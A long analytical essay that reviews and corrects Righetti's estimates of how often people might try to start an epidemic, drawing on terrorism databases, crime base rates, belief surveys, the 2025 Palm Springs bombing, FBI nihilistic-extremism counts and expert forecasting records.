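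Someone attempting to start an epidemic must also accept deaths without limit, keep working for at least a month, and prefer a disease to other weapons. If a third of public mass shooters met each condition, and the conditions were independent, one in 27 would meet all three. If half met each, it would be one in eight, and if a tenth did, one in a thousand. A tenfold reduction is therefore plausible but probably cautious, and the true reduction could be far larger. But the conditions may be correlated. Someone who wants to kill everyone has a reason to prefer a contagious disease and may be more patient than someone with a grudge against his employer.

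The main reason to doubt the factor is that some of the crimes are more visible than others. A mass shooting always makes the news, while someone who spends six weeks trying to grow a pathogen and gives up may leave no trace. This difference could partly explain why such people seem extremely rare, as the specialists' view of ricin cases suggests.

His own figures also conflict with the rule. If attempts are ten times rarer than public mass shootings, there is less than one per 660 million person-years, but he treats the estimate from Hadshar's list, one per 450 million, as a minimum rate. Both could be right if science graduates, the denominator for Hadshar's cases, are more willing than other adults. The figures would also fit if attempts were only about seven times rarer than public mass shootings. The conflict is sharper for biologists with doctorates, to whom he finally assigns 0.3 attempts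 per million people a year, almost the same rate at which airline pilots commit murder-suicide. He gives reasons for assigning biologists a higher rate than other people, but doesn't explain why they should be as likely to spend a month trying to start an epidemic as pilots are to crash an airliner.

The upper bound from pilots is too high to narrow the estimate much. One tenth of 0.33 per million per year, applied to Righetti's 21 million science graduates, allows at most one attempt every 17 months, while Hadshar's cases imply one every 21 years.

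Researchers could replace part of this guesswork by reading the files on the 158 public mass shootings. Eric Harris, one of the Columbine killers, wrote of his hatred of humanity and built several explosives before the attack. If 40 of the 158 killers had likewise spent at least a month preparing to kill as many people as they could, intent and effort would account for only a factor of four, and the gap would reach tenfold only if most of those 40 rejected disease as a weapon. If only one or two had prepared this way, the gap would be closer to a hundredfold even before considering their choice of weapon.

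## From extreme beliefs to violent acts

The rates in the previous sections are all based on what people have done. Righetti also makes an estimate that starts from what people believe. He estimates how many people hold a view that could justify mass death, what share of them support its violent form, what share of those supporters act in a given year, and what share of those acts would aim to cause an epidemic. Multiplying these together gives an expected number of attempts per year. Unlike a count of past plots, this method can produce a rate above zero for a kind of attack that nobody has tried, but it relies on several inputs that nobody has measured directly.

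### Beliefs that could justify mass death

Torres looks for dangerous agents with a thought experiment in which everyone on Earth can reach a "doomsday button". Anyone who pressed it to cause human extinction would have to be willing to die and want everyone else dead. Most terrorists don't meet these conditions. Al-Qaeda wants to change humanity, not end it, and even a suicide bomber usually dies so that his group will survive. But someone who wanted to cripple civilization permanently would not have to be suicidal or want anyone to die.

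Besides states and superintelligent AI, this leaves a few types of people in Torres's classification. Apocalyptic believers think the world must be destroyed to be saved. Radical environmentalists hold that humans are worth no more than any other species, and a few conclude that the planet would be better off without them. Misanthropes, a separate type in Torres's later work, hate humanity or think that ending life would reduce suffering. Idiosyncratic actors have a private grievance that could grow to include everyone.

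Torres's examples show that these beliefs are only loosely linked to killing. James Lee took hostages at the Discovery Channel's building near Washington in 2010 and demanded that people stop having children. Torres thinks he would probably have pressed a button that sterilized everyone. After a zoning dispute, Marvin Heemeyer drove an armoured bulldozer through a Colorado town in 2004 and wrecked many buildings, but only he died. The 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult who killed themselves in 1997 attacked nobody. Torres knows of no notable group that wanted to kill both itself and everyone else.

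People with the same motive can also have different aims. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, therefore distinguishes four: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization, setting off an apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. An environmentalist or a misanthrope could have any of these except apocalyptic war. The aim matters for the calculation because an epidemic suits some aims better than others. Someone who wants to end industrial society, for example, might prefer to attack power stations.

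The number of believers depends almost entirely on how strictly one defines the belief. Torres cites a 2010 Pew poll in which 41 percent of Americans said Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050. At that rate, about 86 million working-age Americans would hold this apocalyptic belief, nearly all of them harmlessly. Even the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which wants humanity to die out, rejects violence and coercion.

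### Righetti's calculation

Righetti, who credits much of the framework to Damon Binder, starts with the 210 million Americans aged 15 to 64 and gives a low and a high value for each later step. The middle values below are the geometric means of each low and high value, and multiplying them reproduces his median.

| Step | Low | High | Middle | Running result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a belief whose extreme version could justify an epidemic | 0.05% | 0.5% | 0.16% | 330,000 people |
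| Support the violent version | 2% | 8% | 4% | 13,000 people |
| Adjustment because these beliefs are already extreme | 1× | 4× | 2× | 27,000 people |
| Act violently in a given year | 1 in 600,000 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 60,000 | 0.44 acts |
| Act by trying to cause an epidemic | 10% | 50% | 22% | 0.1 attempts |

The result is one attempt every ten years among 210 million people, or one per 2.1 billion person-years. Righetti ran the calculation as a simulation, drawing each input at random from its range, and 90 percent of the results fell between 0.0056 and 1.7 attempts a year, about a 300-fold difference.

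Righetti's mean is 0.46 attempts a year, more than four times his median, because a few very high results pull the average up. A forecaster who wants the expected number of attempts should use the mean, or about one attempt every two years. The mean waiting time in his table is much longer, at 47 years, because he averages the waiting times instead of the rates, and the simulations in which almost nobody ever attacks dominate that average.

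He then cuts the estimate roughly tenfold, to one attempt per 110 years, because only about 20 million Americans have the kind of science or engineering degree that he thinks an attacker would need. This assumes that these graduates hold such beliefs, and act on them, as often as everyone else, which may not be true. Torres cites research that the largest group within the Earth Liberation Front, a radical environmental movement, consists of well-educated and technologically literate men.

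Righetti thinks his overall estimate is more likely too low than too high, because he counts only three kinds of belief and leaves out anyone who kills for no ideological reason. He mentions Thomas Crooks, who shot at Donald Trump in 2024 without a clear political motive. A method that counts believers cannot count idiosyncratic actors, who Torres suspects are the most numerous type.

### How often supporters act

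The yearly rate of action accounts for about two thirds of the variance in the result, if each range in the table is a 90 percent interval on a logarithmic scale. Righetti bases this rate on three movements that probably do not want an epidemic but for which there are better data.

| | US jihadists | US far right | UK environmentalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of population in the wider group | 1.1% | 10% | 20% |
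| Share of that group supporting the extreme view | 8% | 2% | 5% |
| Supporters | 184,800 | 451,500 | 455,000 |
| What counts as acting | Joining a foreign jihadist group | Attacks and plots | Criminal charges after protests |
| Acts per year | 29 | 20 | 549 |
| Yearly rate among supporters | 1 in 6,300 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 830 |
| Terrorist attacks or killings per year | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Yearly rate among supporters | 1 in 116,000 | 1 in 650,000 | 1 in 4.6 million |

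His range runs from 1 in 6,000, for Americans joining jihadist groups, to 1 in 600,000, for killings by the far right. He leaves out the environmental figures at both ends. Including them would hardly change the middle, at 1 in 61,000, but would widen the final range of attempts from 300-fold to about 10,000-fold.

The environmental column is the most informative because it shows how much the rate depends on the act. The same 455,000 supporters account for about 5,500 charges for every terrorist attack. An arrest at a protest takes an afternoon and usually leads to a fine, whereas an attacker risks death or prison. A secret project lasting months, with a high chance of failure, is more demanding than anything in the table. The lower half of Righetti's range therefore seems more relevant, unless people with omnicidal beliefs are unusually determined.

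Some of the inputs are also questionable. Righetti cites 4,481 charges against Extinction Rebellion protesters in London between 2019 and 2022, or about 1,100 a year rather than 549. That would make the rate 1 in 400. The share of supporters in the same column comes from a poll of Americans, although the protesters were British. The figure for far-right killings comes from a count of 47 between 1971 and 2022, about three quarters of which were far-right. The count must be of incidents rather than deaths, since the Oklahoma City bombing alone killed 168 people.

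Hadshar's attack rates offer a rough check on Righetti's range. Her rate for people with a lot of sympathy for republican violence in Northern Ireland is equivalent to 1 in 3,800, and the same calculation for loyalist violence gives 1 in 12,300. Among British Muslims who told pollsters they had some sympathy for suicide bombing, the figure was 1 in 85,000. The republican rate is slightly above Righetti's range, and the other two are within it. But Northern Ireland had organized paramilitary groups that could recruit, arm and direct sympathizers, and people who want humanity to end have no comparable groups.

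### Forum members and search counts

Righetti estimates the number of believers by comparing the sizes of online communities. Reddit's environmental forum had about 1.6 million members. Forums for misanthropy and antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to bring people into existence, had between 90,000 and 200,000, 5 to 12 percent as many. Polls suggest that 20 to 40 million Americans are environmentalists. Applying these percentages to that range gives an estimate of one to four million misanthropes, with far fewer deep ecologists and apocalyptic believers.

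Righetti calls the approach "highly imperfect", and his own data support this. He also compares internet searches, and by that measure misanthropy is 2.4 times as popular as environmentalism. Taken literally, this would mean at least 48 million Americans are misanthropes. Misanthropy presumably gets more searches because more people need to look up what the word means.

Forum membership has similar problems. Members live all over the world, joining is free, and some people join to argue or joke. One of the two forums Righetti uses for deep ecology belongs to Extinction Rebellion, a protest movement that wants to prevent extinctions. He suspects that extreme forums attract a larger share of trolls than mainstream ones, in which case even the forums' relative sizes would be misleading.

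His final figure does not follow from the comparison either. The table gives one to four million misanthropes alone, but he concludes that about 450,000 Americans, with a range of 100,000 to one million, might endorse a belief that could justify an epidemic. He may have discounted heavily for insincere members, which would be sensible, but he does not show that step. Replacing 450,000 with two million, the geometric mean of his range for misanthropes, would raise the median from 0.1 to 0.6 attempts a year.

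### Careless answers in polls

Direct polls are least reliable for rare opinions. Suppose one respondent in ten pays no attention and ticks "yes" or "no" at random. Half of them will tick "yes", adding five percentage points to the result. If 40 percent of the public holds a view, the poll will report 41 percent, close to the true figure. If 1 percent holds it, the poll will report about 6 percent. Righetti estimates that 0.2 percent of adults hold beliefs that could justify an epidemic. In a poll on those beliefs, careless "yes" answers would outnumber sincere ones by more than 25 to one.

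Surveys of support for political violence have this problem. For the American far right, Righetti uses an estimate from Westwood and colleagues (2022) that adjusts for disengaged respondents and puts support for political murder at about 2 percent. The wording of the question matters too. Hadshar's looser definition of a supporter gives one right-wing attack a year per 4.7 million supporters, while Righetti's table gives one per 22,000, even though their counts of right-wing violence are close.

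A survey that overstates support distorts the final estimate less than one might expect, because the support figure enters the calculation twice. Suppose only 4 percent of American Muslims, not 8 percent, really support suicide bombing in defence of Islam. The same number of jihadist recruits would then come from half as many supporters, so the rate at which supporters join would be 1 in 3,100 instead of 1 in 6,300. If surveys exaggerated support among misanthropes in the same proportion, the two errors would cancel.

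The exaggerations cancel only if they are the same, and there is no survey of misanthropes to check this. Righetti also mixes sources. His 2 percent for the far right comes from a study that corrected for inattention, but he mentions no such correction for the 8 percent. Nothing cancels in the first step, so if careless answers or trolls make the number of believers three times too high, the final estimate is also three times too high.

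### Cruel wishes

Psychologists who study "dark" personality traits report much higher numbers. According to *What is malevolence?*, a review of this research, more than 16 percent of over 37,000 survey respondents agreed that they "would like to make some people suffer", even if they had to suffer too. About 3 percent of people who took the trait questionnaires at DarkFactor.org gave a set of answers that would be concerning, according to the review, in someone with great influence over advanced AI. Psychopathy and narcissistic personality disorder each affect roughly 2 percent of the population or more.

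These figures are poor estimates of willingness to commit mass murder. Respondents may take "some people" to mean a former husband or a school bully. People who choose to take an online test of their dark side may not be typical. According to the review, the traits also lie on a continuum, so the number of "psychopaths" depends on a fairly arbitrary cut-off.

Very few people who would like to make someone suffer commit mass violence. If 16 percent of working-age Americans have this wish, that is about 34 million people. The United States averaged about 20 mass shootings a year in the data Righetti uses. Even if every shooter came from this group, only about one in 1.7 million of its members committed a mass shooting in a given year.

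Traits could still help explain who acts. According to the review, callousness tends to go together with impulsiveness and a lack of long-term goals, which is reassuring because impulsive people are less likely to gain and keep power. The same traits should also make them less likely to finish a project that takes months of careful work. It would be more useful to know how many people are both callous and patient, but we can't work that out from the 16 percent figure.

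### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, a 25-year-old who believed that life should end, detonated a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. He killed himself, injured several other people and destroyed the building. The Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* describes his motive as a mix of antinatalism and "pro-mortalism", the belief that non-existence is best. He objected that people are born without their consent.

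Prosecutors allege that Bartkus did not plan the attack alone. They charged Daniel Park, aged 32, with sending him large quantities of explosive precursors. They also allege that Park shared Bartkus's views and stayed with him for two weeks that winter, when the two ran experiments in Bartkus's garage. OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025) reports that the two met in fringe online forums through their shared opposition to procreation. Court records show that Bartkus used an AI chat application to research explosives.

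GNET identifies his ideology as "efilism", a belief that nobody had linked to violent extremism before. A forecaster who relied on historical attacks would have had no reason to count efilists before May 2025. Estimates based on beliefs, by contrast, can overstate the danger. Many obscure groups hold alarming views, and choosing one as the denominator after it has produced an attack makes it look more dangerous than it would have in advance.

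The case nevertheless gives a rough test of Righetti's calculation. His middle values imply that one believer in 750,000 commits a violent act each year. If the antinatalist and misanthropic forums had 200,000 members for ten years and produced one attack, the observed rate is one per two million person-years, with a 95 percent interval from 1 in 80 million to 1 in 360,000. Righetti's figure is inside that interval, but a figure a hundred times lower would be too.

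His middle values also imply about seven violent acts by American believers between 2010 and 2025. The clearest cases described here are Lee and Bartkus. Two cases are only just compatible with an expected seven, so the calculation may overstate how often such people turn violent. But a thorough search might find more cases. Including school shooters who wrote that they hated humanity would also change the result considerably.

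The bombing is less clear evidence of willingness to cause mass death. Preparations began by January and lasted until May, long enough to meet Righetti's requirement of a month's serious effort. But according to OPB, the clinic was closed that day and no embryos were harmed. A bomber who wanted the highest possible death toll would have chosen a busier place. Bartkus seems to have wanted to attack reproduction itself, and we do not know whether he would have released a disease if he could have.

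### Nihilistic violent extremism

The FBI now has a category for some of these people, "nihilistic violent extremists", which it defines as those who commit crimes for political, social or religious goals that stem mainly from "a hatred of society at large" and a wish to make it collapse. Beck, Hughes and Ware (2026), in *I'm angry that I exist*, trace the term to a March 2025 court filing about Nikita Casap, a teenager accused of killing his parents as part of a plan to assassinate President Trump. A CNN investigation, published in Spanish by WTOP News as *Crece la alarma del FBI por una violenta red en línea* (2026), lists the Palm Springs bombing among attacks attributed to such extremism.

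The number of cases has risen quickly:

| Date | Figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | "A large chunk" of 1,700 domestic terrorism investigations | FBI director Kash Patel |
| December 2025 | More than 350 investigations | FBI |
| March 2026 | About 425 investigations | Seamus Hughes, terrorism researcher |
| November 2026 | More than 1,474 pending cases, up about 85% this year | FBI deputy director Christopher Raia |

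The September figure comes from Phillips's *FBI’s Patel confirms 1,700 domestic terrorism cases being investigated* (2025), and the December figure comes from NCITE's *Prosecuting Nihilistic Violent Extremism* (2025). Raia was a witness at the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Worldwide Threats to the Homeland* hearing on 18 November. Prokerala reported his figures in *US: FBI reports 85 pc rise in 'nihilistic' extremism cases* (2026).

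These numbers cannot all come from the same series. If 1,474 cases are 85 percent more than at the start of the year, there were about 800 in January, more than twice the December figure. The FBI may have widened the category, or the earlier counts may have covered only particular networks. Hughes thinks the rise is partly real and partly due to relabeling, because the current administration is reluctant to use the term "domestic terrorism". He says officials have sometimes applied the new term even to people who set fire to Tesla dealerships.

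The category also includes crimes that have little to do with mass murder. Many cases involve 764, an online network whose members blackmail children into harming themselves. Homeland Security News Wire's *‘Nihilistic Violent Extremism’ Isn’t a Thing* argues for abandoning the term because it covers neo-Nazis, extortionists, hackers and mass shooters alike. Just Security's *Nihilistic Violent Extremism* defends it as an advance in counterterrorism. The term may well help the FBI assign investigators, but the critics have the better case when the goal is to estimate willingness. Most of the people under investigation may never have considered killing anyone, so it means almost nothing that 1,474 divided by the American population is 4.3 per million, about 9,000 times Righetti's median rate of epidemic attempts.

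Jacob Ware, a researcher who studies the movement, cites a narrower and more useful count from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank. By October 2025, it had found 16 attacks or plots since the start of 2024 inspired by the "true crime community", an online subculture that celebrates school shooters and sometimes imitates them. Ware names four of the attacks and says all four ended in suicide, so the attackers met the first of Torres's two conditions for wanting extinction. It is doubtful that they met the second. Hughes thinks they choose schools partly because school shootings get more publicity, and someone who wants fame needs an audience that outlives him.

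Hughes adds that many of them start with violence and pick up an ideology later, copying passages from earlier killers' manifestos. Righetti makes a similar point about lone attackers, who may decide to kill first and then find a justification. Counting people with extreme beliefs would miss such attackers until after they had decided to kill.

All 16 attacks and plots targeted schools, and none aimed at an epidemic. If these attackers resemble the people in Righetti's calculation, at most about 17 percent of such people would choose an epidemic, at the 95 percent confidence level. That would rule out most of his range of 10 to 50 percent. But a teenager with a gun could not have started an epidemic even if he had wanted to, so these attackers may have chosen schools only because they were able to attack them.

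## Combining the methods into one rate and checking it against forecasts

Righetti uses data on past plots, other crimes and extreme beliefs to estimate how often people would try to cause an epidemic. Each source has its own biases. The table shows the estimates on one scale, along with the results of a survey of specialists.

| Evidence | Attempts per million person-years | How Righetti uses it |
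|---|---|---|
| Attempts to obtain biological agents, from START's database | 0.01 | Rough estimate |
| Groups that sought unconventional weapons, from Hadshar's list | 0.0022 | Minimum |
| Individuals with signs of omnicidal intent | 0.0012–0.0071 | Minimum |
| Plots against US presidents | 0.0024 | Close to a best guess |
| Public mass shootings in the US | 0.015 | Maximum, at least ten times too high |
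| Murder-suicides by airline pilots | 0.33 | Maximum, at least ten times too high |
| Extreme beliefs | 0.0005 (0.00003–0.008) | Minimum |
| Survey answers about non-experts | 0.1 (0.01–10) | Maximum |
| Survey answers about biologists with doctorates | 10 (0.03–33) | Maximum |

Without the survey and the two crimes that serve only as maximums, the estimates run from 0.0005 to 0.01, a twentyfold range. The rates Righetti finally uses are all at least 0.01, the top of that range.

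### The adopted rates

Righetti divides potential attackers into three groups, counting only people who could afford the equipment. The last column shows each group's rate multiplied by the group's size.

| Group | People worldwide | Adopted rate per million per year | 90% credible interval | Implied attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with a laboratory doctorate | 150,000 | 0.3 | 0.03–3 | One every 22 years |
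| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 0.03 | 0.003–0.3 | One every 20 months |
| Other people | 200 million | 0.01 | 0.003–0.3 | Two a year |

The interval for other people looks like a copying error, because it is the same as the interval for graduates even though the rate is a third as high. An interval as wide as the other two and centred on 0.01 would run from 0.001 to 0.1.

Together the three rates imply about 2.6 attempts a year. Most would fail early, because few of these people have the skills. Even so, the number is hard to reconcile with START's database, which contains no biological attacks or attempts after 2011 except those with toxins. If the rates are right, about 34 people made such an attempt between 2012 and 2024, and none of their attempts are in the database. This is possible, given the gaps in the public record, but almost every attempt would have had to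 stay secret.

### Errors in the arithmetic

Righetti's main text and appendix give different rates for plots against presidents. The appendix gives one plot per 410 million person-years. The main text gives 32 plots per 400 million person-years, or 0.08 per million, and rounds this up to 0.1. Righetti seems to have mistaken the person-years per plot for the total across all 32 plots. The correct rate is 0.0024 per million, about 40 times lower than 0.1.

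The main text's 0.01 for attempts to obtain unconventional weapons should likewise be 0.003, because it rests on too few person-years.

Righetti doesn't show how he gets from these figures to 0.03 for graduates. He may have taken the geometric mean of 0.01 and 0.1 (the square root of their product), which is 0.032. With the corrected inputs, the same calculation gives 0.003, the bottom of his credible interval.

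He has already allowed for secret plots, so they are not a good reason to go back to 0.03. He thinks epidemic terrorism is more than ten times rarer than presidential plots, but sets the two rates equal because he suspects that many attempts go unrecorded. For unconventional weapons, he assumes that the cases missing from the record roughly offset the recorded cases involving people who would never have chosen a virus. A forecaster who makes a larger allowance for secret plots would have to justify it.

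The estimate in the appendix is that one person in a billion would make a serious attempt in a given year, or 0.001 per million, with an interval from 0.0002 to 0.02. The main text's estimate of 0.03 per million is thirty times higher and lies above that interval. Righetti does not explain the difference.

The appendix also has smaller errors. He writes that 20 million people would make one attempt in 25 years at this rate, but it would take them 50 years. The 25-year figure would fit a rate of one in 500 million, the midpoint of his interval on a logarithmic scale, so he may have mixed up two versions of the estimate. He also says the interval spans three orders of magnitude, but its ends differ by a factor of 100, or two orders of magnitude.

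The next table shows how much the choice matters for 20 million graduates. The last column assumes that their number has been constant since 1970.

| Rate per million per year | Source | Time between attempts | Expected attempts, 1970–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | Main text | 20 months | 32 |
| 0.003 | Main text with corrected inputs | 17 years | 3.2 |
| 0.001 | Appendix | 50 years | 1.1 |

Hadshar's review of past groups gives about 2.5 expected cases for the same period. That fits the two lower rates well, but a rate of 0.03 would mean her list is missing more than nine in ten attempts.

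These differences affect Righetti's overall estimate of risk less than their size suggests. In his baseline, biologists account for about two thirds of the expected attempts by people able to succeed, so lowering the graduates' rate from 0.03 to 0.001 reduces the total by only about 30 percent. The reduction would be much larger if AI made a large share of graduates able to succeed.

### How to average estimates that disagree

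In the appendix, Righetti averages an estimate from past incidents (one in 450 million), which he thinks is probably too high, with his estimate from beliefs (one in 2.1 billion), which he thinks is probably too low. He doesn't say which kind of average he uses, but the geometric mean, one in 970 million, matches his result. The arithmetic mean is one in 740 million.

The arithmetic and geometric means are close here because the two estimates differ only by a factor of five. The choice between them matters more when methods disagree widely. Suppose one method gives 0.001 attempts per million people a year and another gives 0.1, and a forecaster thinks each is equally likely to be right. Among 20 million people, the first implies 0.02 attempts a year and the second implies 2. The expected number is the arithmetic mean, 1.01, so using the geometric mean, 0.2, would underestimate it by a factor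 of about five.

However, one absurdly high estimate can determine the arithmetic mean, whereas the geometric mean limits its influence. The geometric mean is better when the estimates are noisy guesses at the same quantity and some are probably careless. The arithmetic mean is better when each method has a real chance of being right and the purpose is to predict the number of attempts.

Neither gives the right chance of at least one attempt. In the example, that chance is 2 percent a year under the first method and 86 percent under the second, so the forecaster should give the average of the two, 44 percent. Using the average rate of 1.01 in the usual formula would give 64 percent.

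A median, like a geometric mean, can understate the expected number. The mean of Righetti's calculation from beliefs is 0.0022 per million, equal to the rate from Hadshar's list, so the two methods disagree mainly because he used the median. If his adopted rates are medians, they are also too low. If the intervals are log-normal as well, the mean rates are 2.7 times the medians, or 0.08 for graduates and 0.8 for biologists.

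Righetti's conclusion of one in a billion is lower than both of the minimums he gives for the true rate, which are one in 500 million, based on Hadshar's list, and one in 800 million, based on individual cases. Averaging minimums as if they were estimates can produce this kind of contradiction. A rate of about 0.003 for graduates is consistent with both minimums and with the corrected figures from the main text. It is somewhat higher than a tenth of the rate for public mass shootings, but Righetti only guessed that factor of ten. The 0.003 rate seems a better central estimate than either 0.03 or 0.001, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

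### The higher rate for biologists

The rate for biologists has the least support of the three. Righetti sets it above the others because biologists are more aware of the option and more likely to succeed. Both reasons are plausible, but neither implies ten times the rate for other graduates.

The rate of 0.3 per million equals Hadshar's rate for all terrorist attacks in the West. Her count omits unfinished plots, but even allowing for them, 0.3 seems high for an aim as rare as causing mass harm.

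The historical record doesn't rule out a rate of 0.3 per million biologists per year. If there had always been 150,000 such biologists, we would expect 2.4 attempts since 1970, with a 9 percent chance of seeing none. Counting Seiichi Endo, Aum Shinrikyo's chief biologist, and Bruce Ivins would give a rate of 0.25 per million, close to Righetti's figure. But Endo worked for a large organization, which Righetti's model of lone attackers excludes, and Ivins probably did not want mass death. The top of the interval, 3 per million, would mean 24 attempts, nearly all of which would have to have gone unnoticed.

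If biologists were only as willing as Righetti's other graduates, the time between their attempts would rise from 22 years to 220. In his baseline, the expected number of attempts by capable people would fall by nearly 60 percent, twice as much as it falls when the graduates' rate is cut thirtyfold.

Righetti asked six specialists and five superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) to review his model in March and April 2025. Their median ranges were mostly similar to his, although the median superforecaster gave graduates a range about three times higher, from 0.01 to 1. This agreement is weak support because the reviewers had first read his reasoning and estimates, which he acknowledges could have anchored them.

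The reviewers' comments show more disagreement than the medians do. Four reviewers thought that people with technical degrees were less likely to radicalize, one of them because such people tend to be financially successful. Two argued the opposite. The reasons reviewers gave for a higher rate included the personalities of senior scientists and recent cuts to American science funding. One reviewer rejected the idea that people without a science degree are thirty times less willing than biologists with doctorates.

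### What specialists said about intent

In a larger survey for the Forecasting Research Institute, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters for their own estimates before the respondents had seen Righetti's. The survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, is not fully independent of Righetti's report because he is a co-author.

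The researchers asked what proportion of several groups would spend at least a month of 2026 trying to create an epidemic weapon "with a meaningful intention to kill more than 10,000 people". According to Righetti's appendix, the typical answer for expert biologists was about one in 100,000, with a range from one in 30,000 to one in 30 million. For non-experts it was one in 10 million, with a range from one in 100,000 to one in 100 million. His main text gives different ranges, with a top of one in 10,000 for both groups. Two people's answers implied one in 1,000.

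Righetti treats the survey as an upper bound because he finds some answers unreasonably high and suspects that people misread the question. He has good grounds for this, although discarding answers for being too high can be a way of protecting one's own view. A rate of one in 1,000 would mean 150 biologists a year trying to cause an epidemic. Even one in 100,000 would mean 1.5 a year, or 81 since 1970 if the number of biologists had been constant.

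The high answers also fit badly with the same group's risk estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert gave a 0.3 percent annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. If biologists made 1.5 attempts a year, that estimate would imply that at most one attempt in 500 causes such an epidemic. Yet Righetti calculates from the survey's median answers that about 11 percent of such biologists could make an influenza virus. Making a virus is only one step towards an epidemic, and the two medians may come from different people, but the gap suggests that many respondents overstated intent.

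One reason may be that people find it hard to express very small probabilities. If the form asked for a percentage, a respondent who typed 0.1 percent to mean "almost nobody" would have said one in 1,000. To say one in 10 million, they would have had to type 0.00001 percent. Righetti later gave his reviewers comparisons to help with this. For example, about one American in 60,000 is a neurosurgeon, and lightning strikes about one person in a million each year.

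The specialists also probably had little expertise in motives. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited them from leading molecular biology laboratories, a synthetic biology consortium, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. Nearly three quarters had studied biology or medicine, which is more useful for estimating who could make a virus than who would want to.

The survey may still have influenced Righetti's rates. It is the only one of his methods that gives separate rates for biologists and other people, and its rate for biologists is 100 times higher. He sets his own rate for biologists at ten times the rate for other graduates, which looks like a cautious version of the survey's result.

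### How well such forecasters do

Some of the forecasters' other predictions can now be checked. Most participants in the 2025 survey thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

A later group of forecasters made the opposite mistake. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks over eight weeks, some with help from mid-2025 AI models and the rest with only the internet. The median forecaster expected 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the internet-only group to complete the three main tasks, but only 5.2 and 6.6 percent did. Superforecasters came closest, and virologists did worst, expecting 40 and 30 percent.

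The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a major outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Their median was 0.3 percent, but the middle half of their answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell to 0.2 percent.

These results are a reason to trust superforecasters somewhat more than virologists on how novices perform in a laboratory. They are much weaker evidence about intent, because none of the resolved questions were about what people wanted to do. Participants' answers were also closer together in the second round, but Parry and colleagues had shown them each other's forecasts as well as the results, so some may have just moved towards the group.

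### Forecasts of attacks since 2005

Older forecasts of terrorism with unconventional weapons can be checked against more years of events. The best known come from Senator Richard Lugar's 2005 survey, which covered 85 mostly American experts, according to the NZ Herald. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) lists the experts' average estimates of the probability of an attack within ten years: 29.2 percent for nuclear, 40 percent for radiological, 32.6 percent for biological and 30.5 percent for chemical. These estimates were for attacks anywhere in the world, although a paper that the laboratory quotes describes them as risks to the United States.

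The averages overstate how alarmed most of the experts were. For a nuclear attack within five years, CBS News reported an average estimate of 16.4 percent, but the Acronym Institute's *29% probability of nuclear attack in the next ten years* (2005) gives a median of 10 percent. A minority with high estimates pulled up the average.

Fox News' *Study 50 Percent Chance of WMD Attack* reports that Lugar's staff compounded the answers about each of the four attacks to get his widely quoted figure of 70 percent for any of them within ten years. The survey did not ask for that figure directly. If the four risks were independent, the averages would give 80 percent, so the staff must have used a different method or different inputs. A Lugar aide called 70 percent "a very conservative estimate".

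By mid-2015 there had been no nuclear attack, and no terrorist had caused mass casualties with a radiological or biological weapon. The chemical forecast is harder to score because the survey's published results do not separate states from terrorists. Sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013, but most governments that investigated blamed the Syrian state.

The decade without a nuclear attack after 2005 is only weak evidence against the experts' forecasts. Someone who gives an event a 16 percent chance expects it not to happen, so a post on Arms Control Wonk (2009) was wrong to suggest, after four quiet years, that 2010 would have to be gruesome for the five-year forecasts to be valid. Over ten years, the experts gave a nuclear attack a 29.2 percent chance, which left a 71 percent chance of no attack. A sceptic who gave an attack a 1 percent chance would have put the chance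 of no attack at 99 percent, so the quiet decade favours the sceptic by only 1.4 to 1. Someone who had thought both forecasts equally credible in 2005 should have put 58 percent on the sceptic's forecast by 2015.

Combining several forecasts helps a little. If a sceptic had given nuclear, radiological and biological attacks a 1 percent chance each, the absence of all three would favour the sceptic by 3.4 to 1, assuming independent risks. But rejecting a steady 29.2 percent risk of nuclear attack per decade at the 95 percent confidence level would take about 87 years without one.

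Other predictions have been hard to score because of their wording. In December 2008, a commission set up by the US Congress predicted that terrorists were likely to use a biological or nuclear weapon somewhere in the world within five years (Arms Control Association, *WMD Commission Issues Findings*). No major attack followed, but the forecast, read literally, might cover a letter containing ricin. That reading would make it almost certain to come true and of little use to anyone worried about mass death.

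The astronomer Martin Rees made a clearer prediction when he bet the psychologist Steven Pinker that bioterror or a biological accident would cause a million casualties in a single event beginning by the end of 2020. No terrorist attack came near that number, but the bet also covers accidents, so the disputed origin of COVID-19 affects who was right. If the virus leaked from a laboratory, Rees's prediction would have come true without anyone intending to kill.

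Experts using similar models can also reach very different estimates. Righetti cites Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, who both broke nuclear terrorism into steps and multiplied the probabilities. Bunn's 2006 model gave a 29 percent chance of an attack within ten years. Mueller, a prominent sceptic, listed about twenty obstacles and pointed out that even with a 50 percent chance of passing each one, a group would succeed about once in a million attempts. Bunn's figure is for the whole world over a decade and Mueller's is for one attempt, but the two would match only if there were more than 300,000 attempts in that decade.

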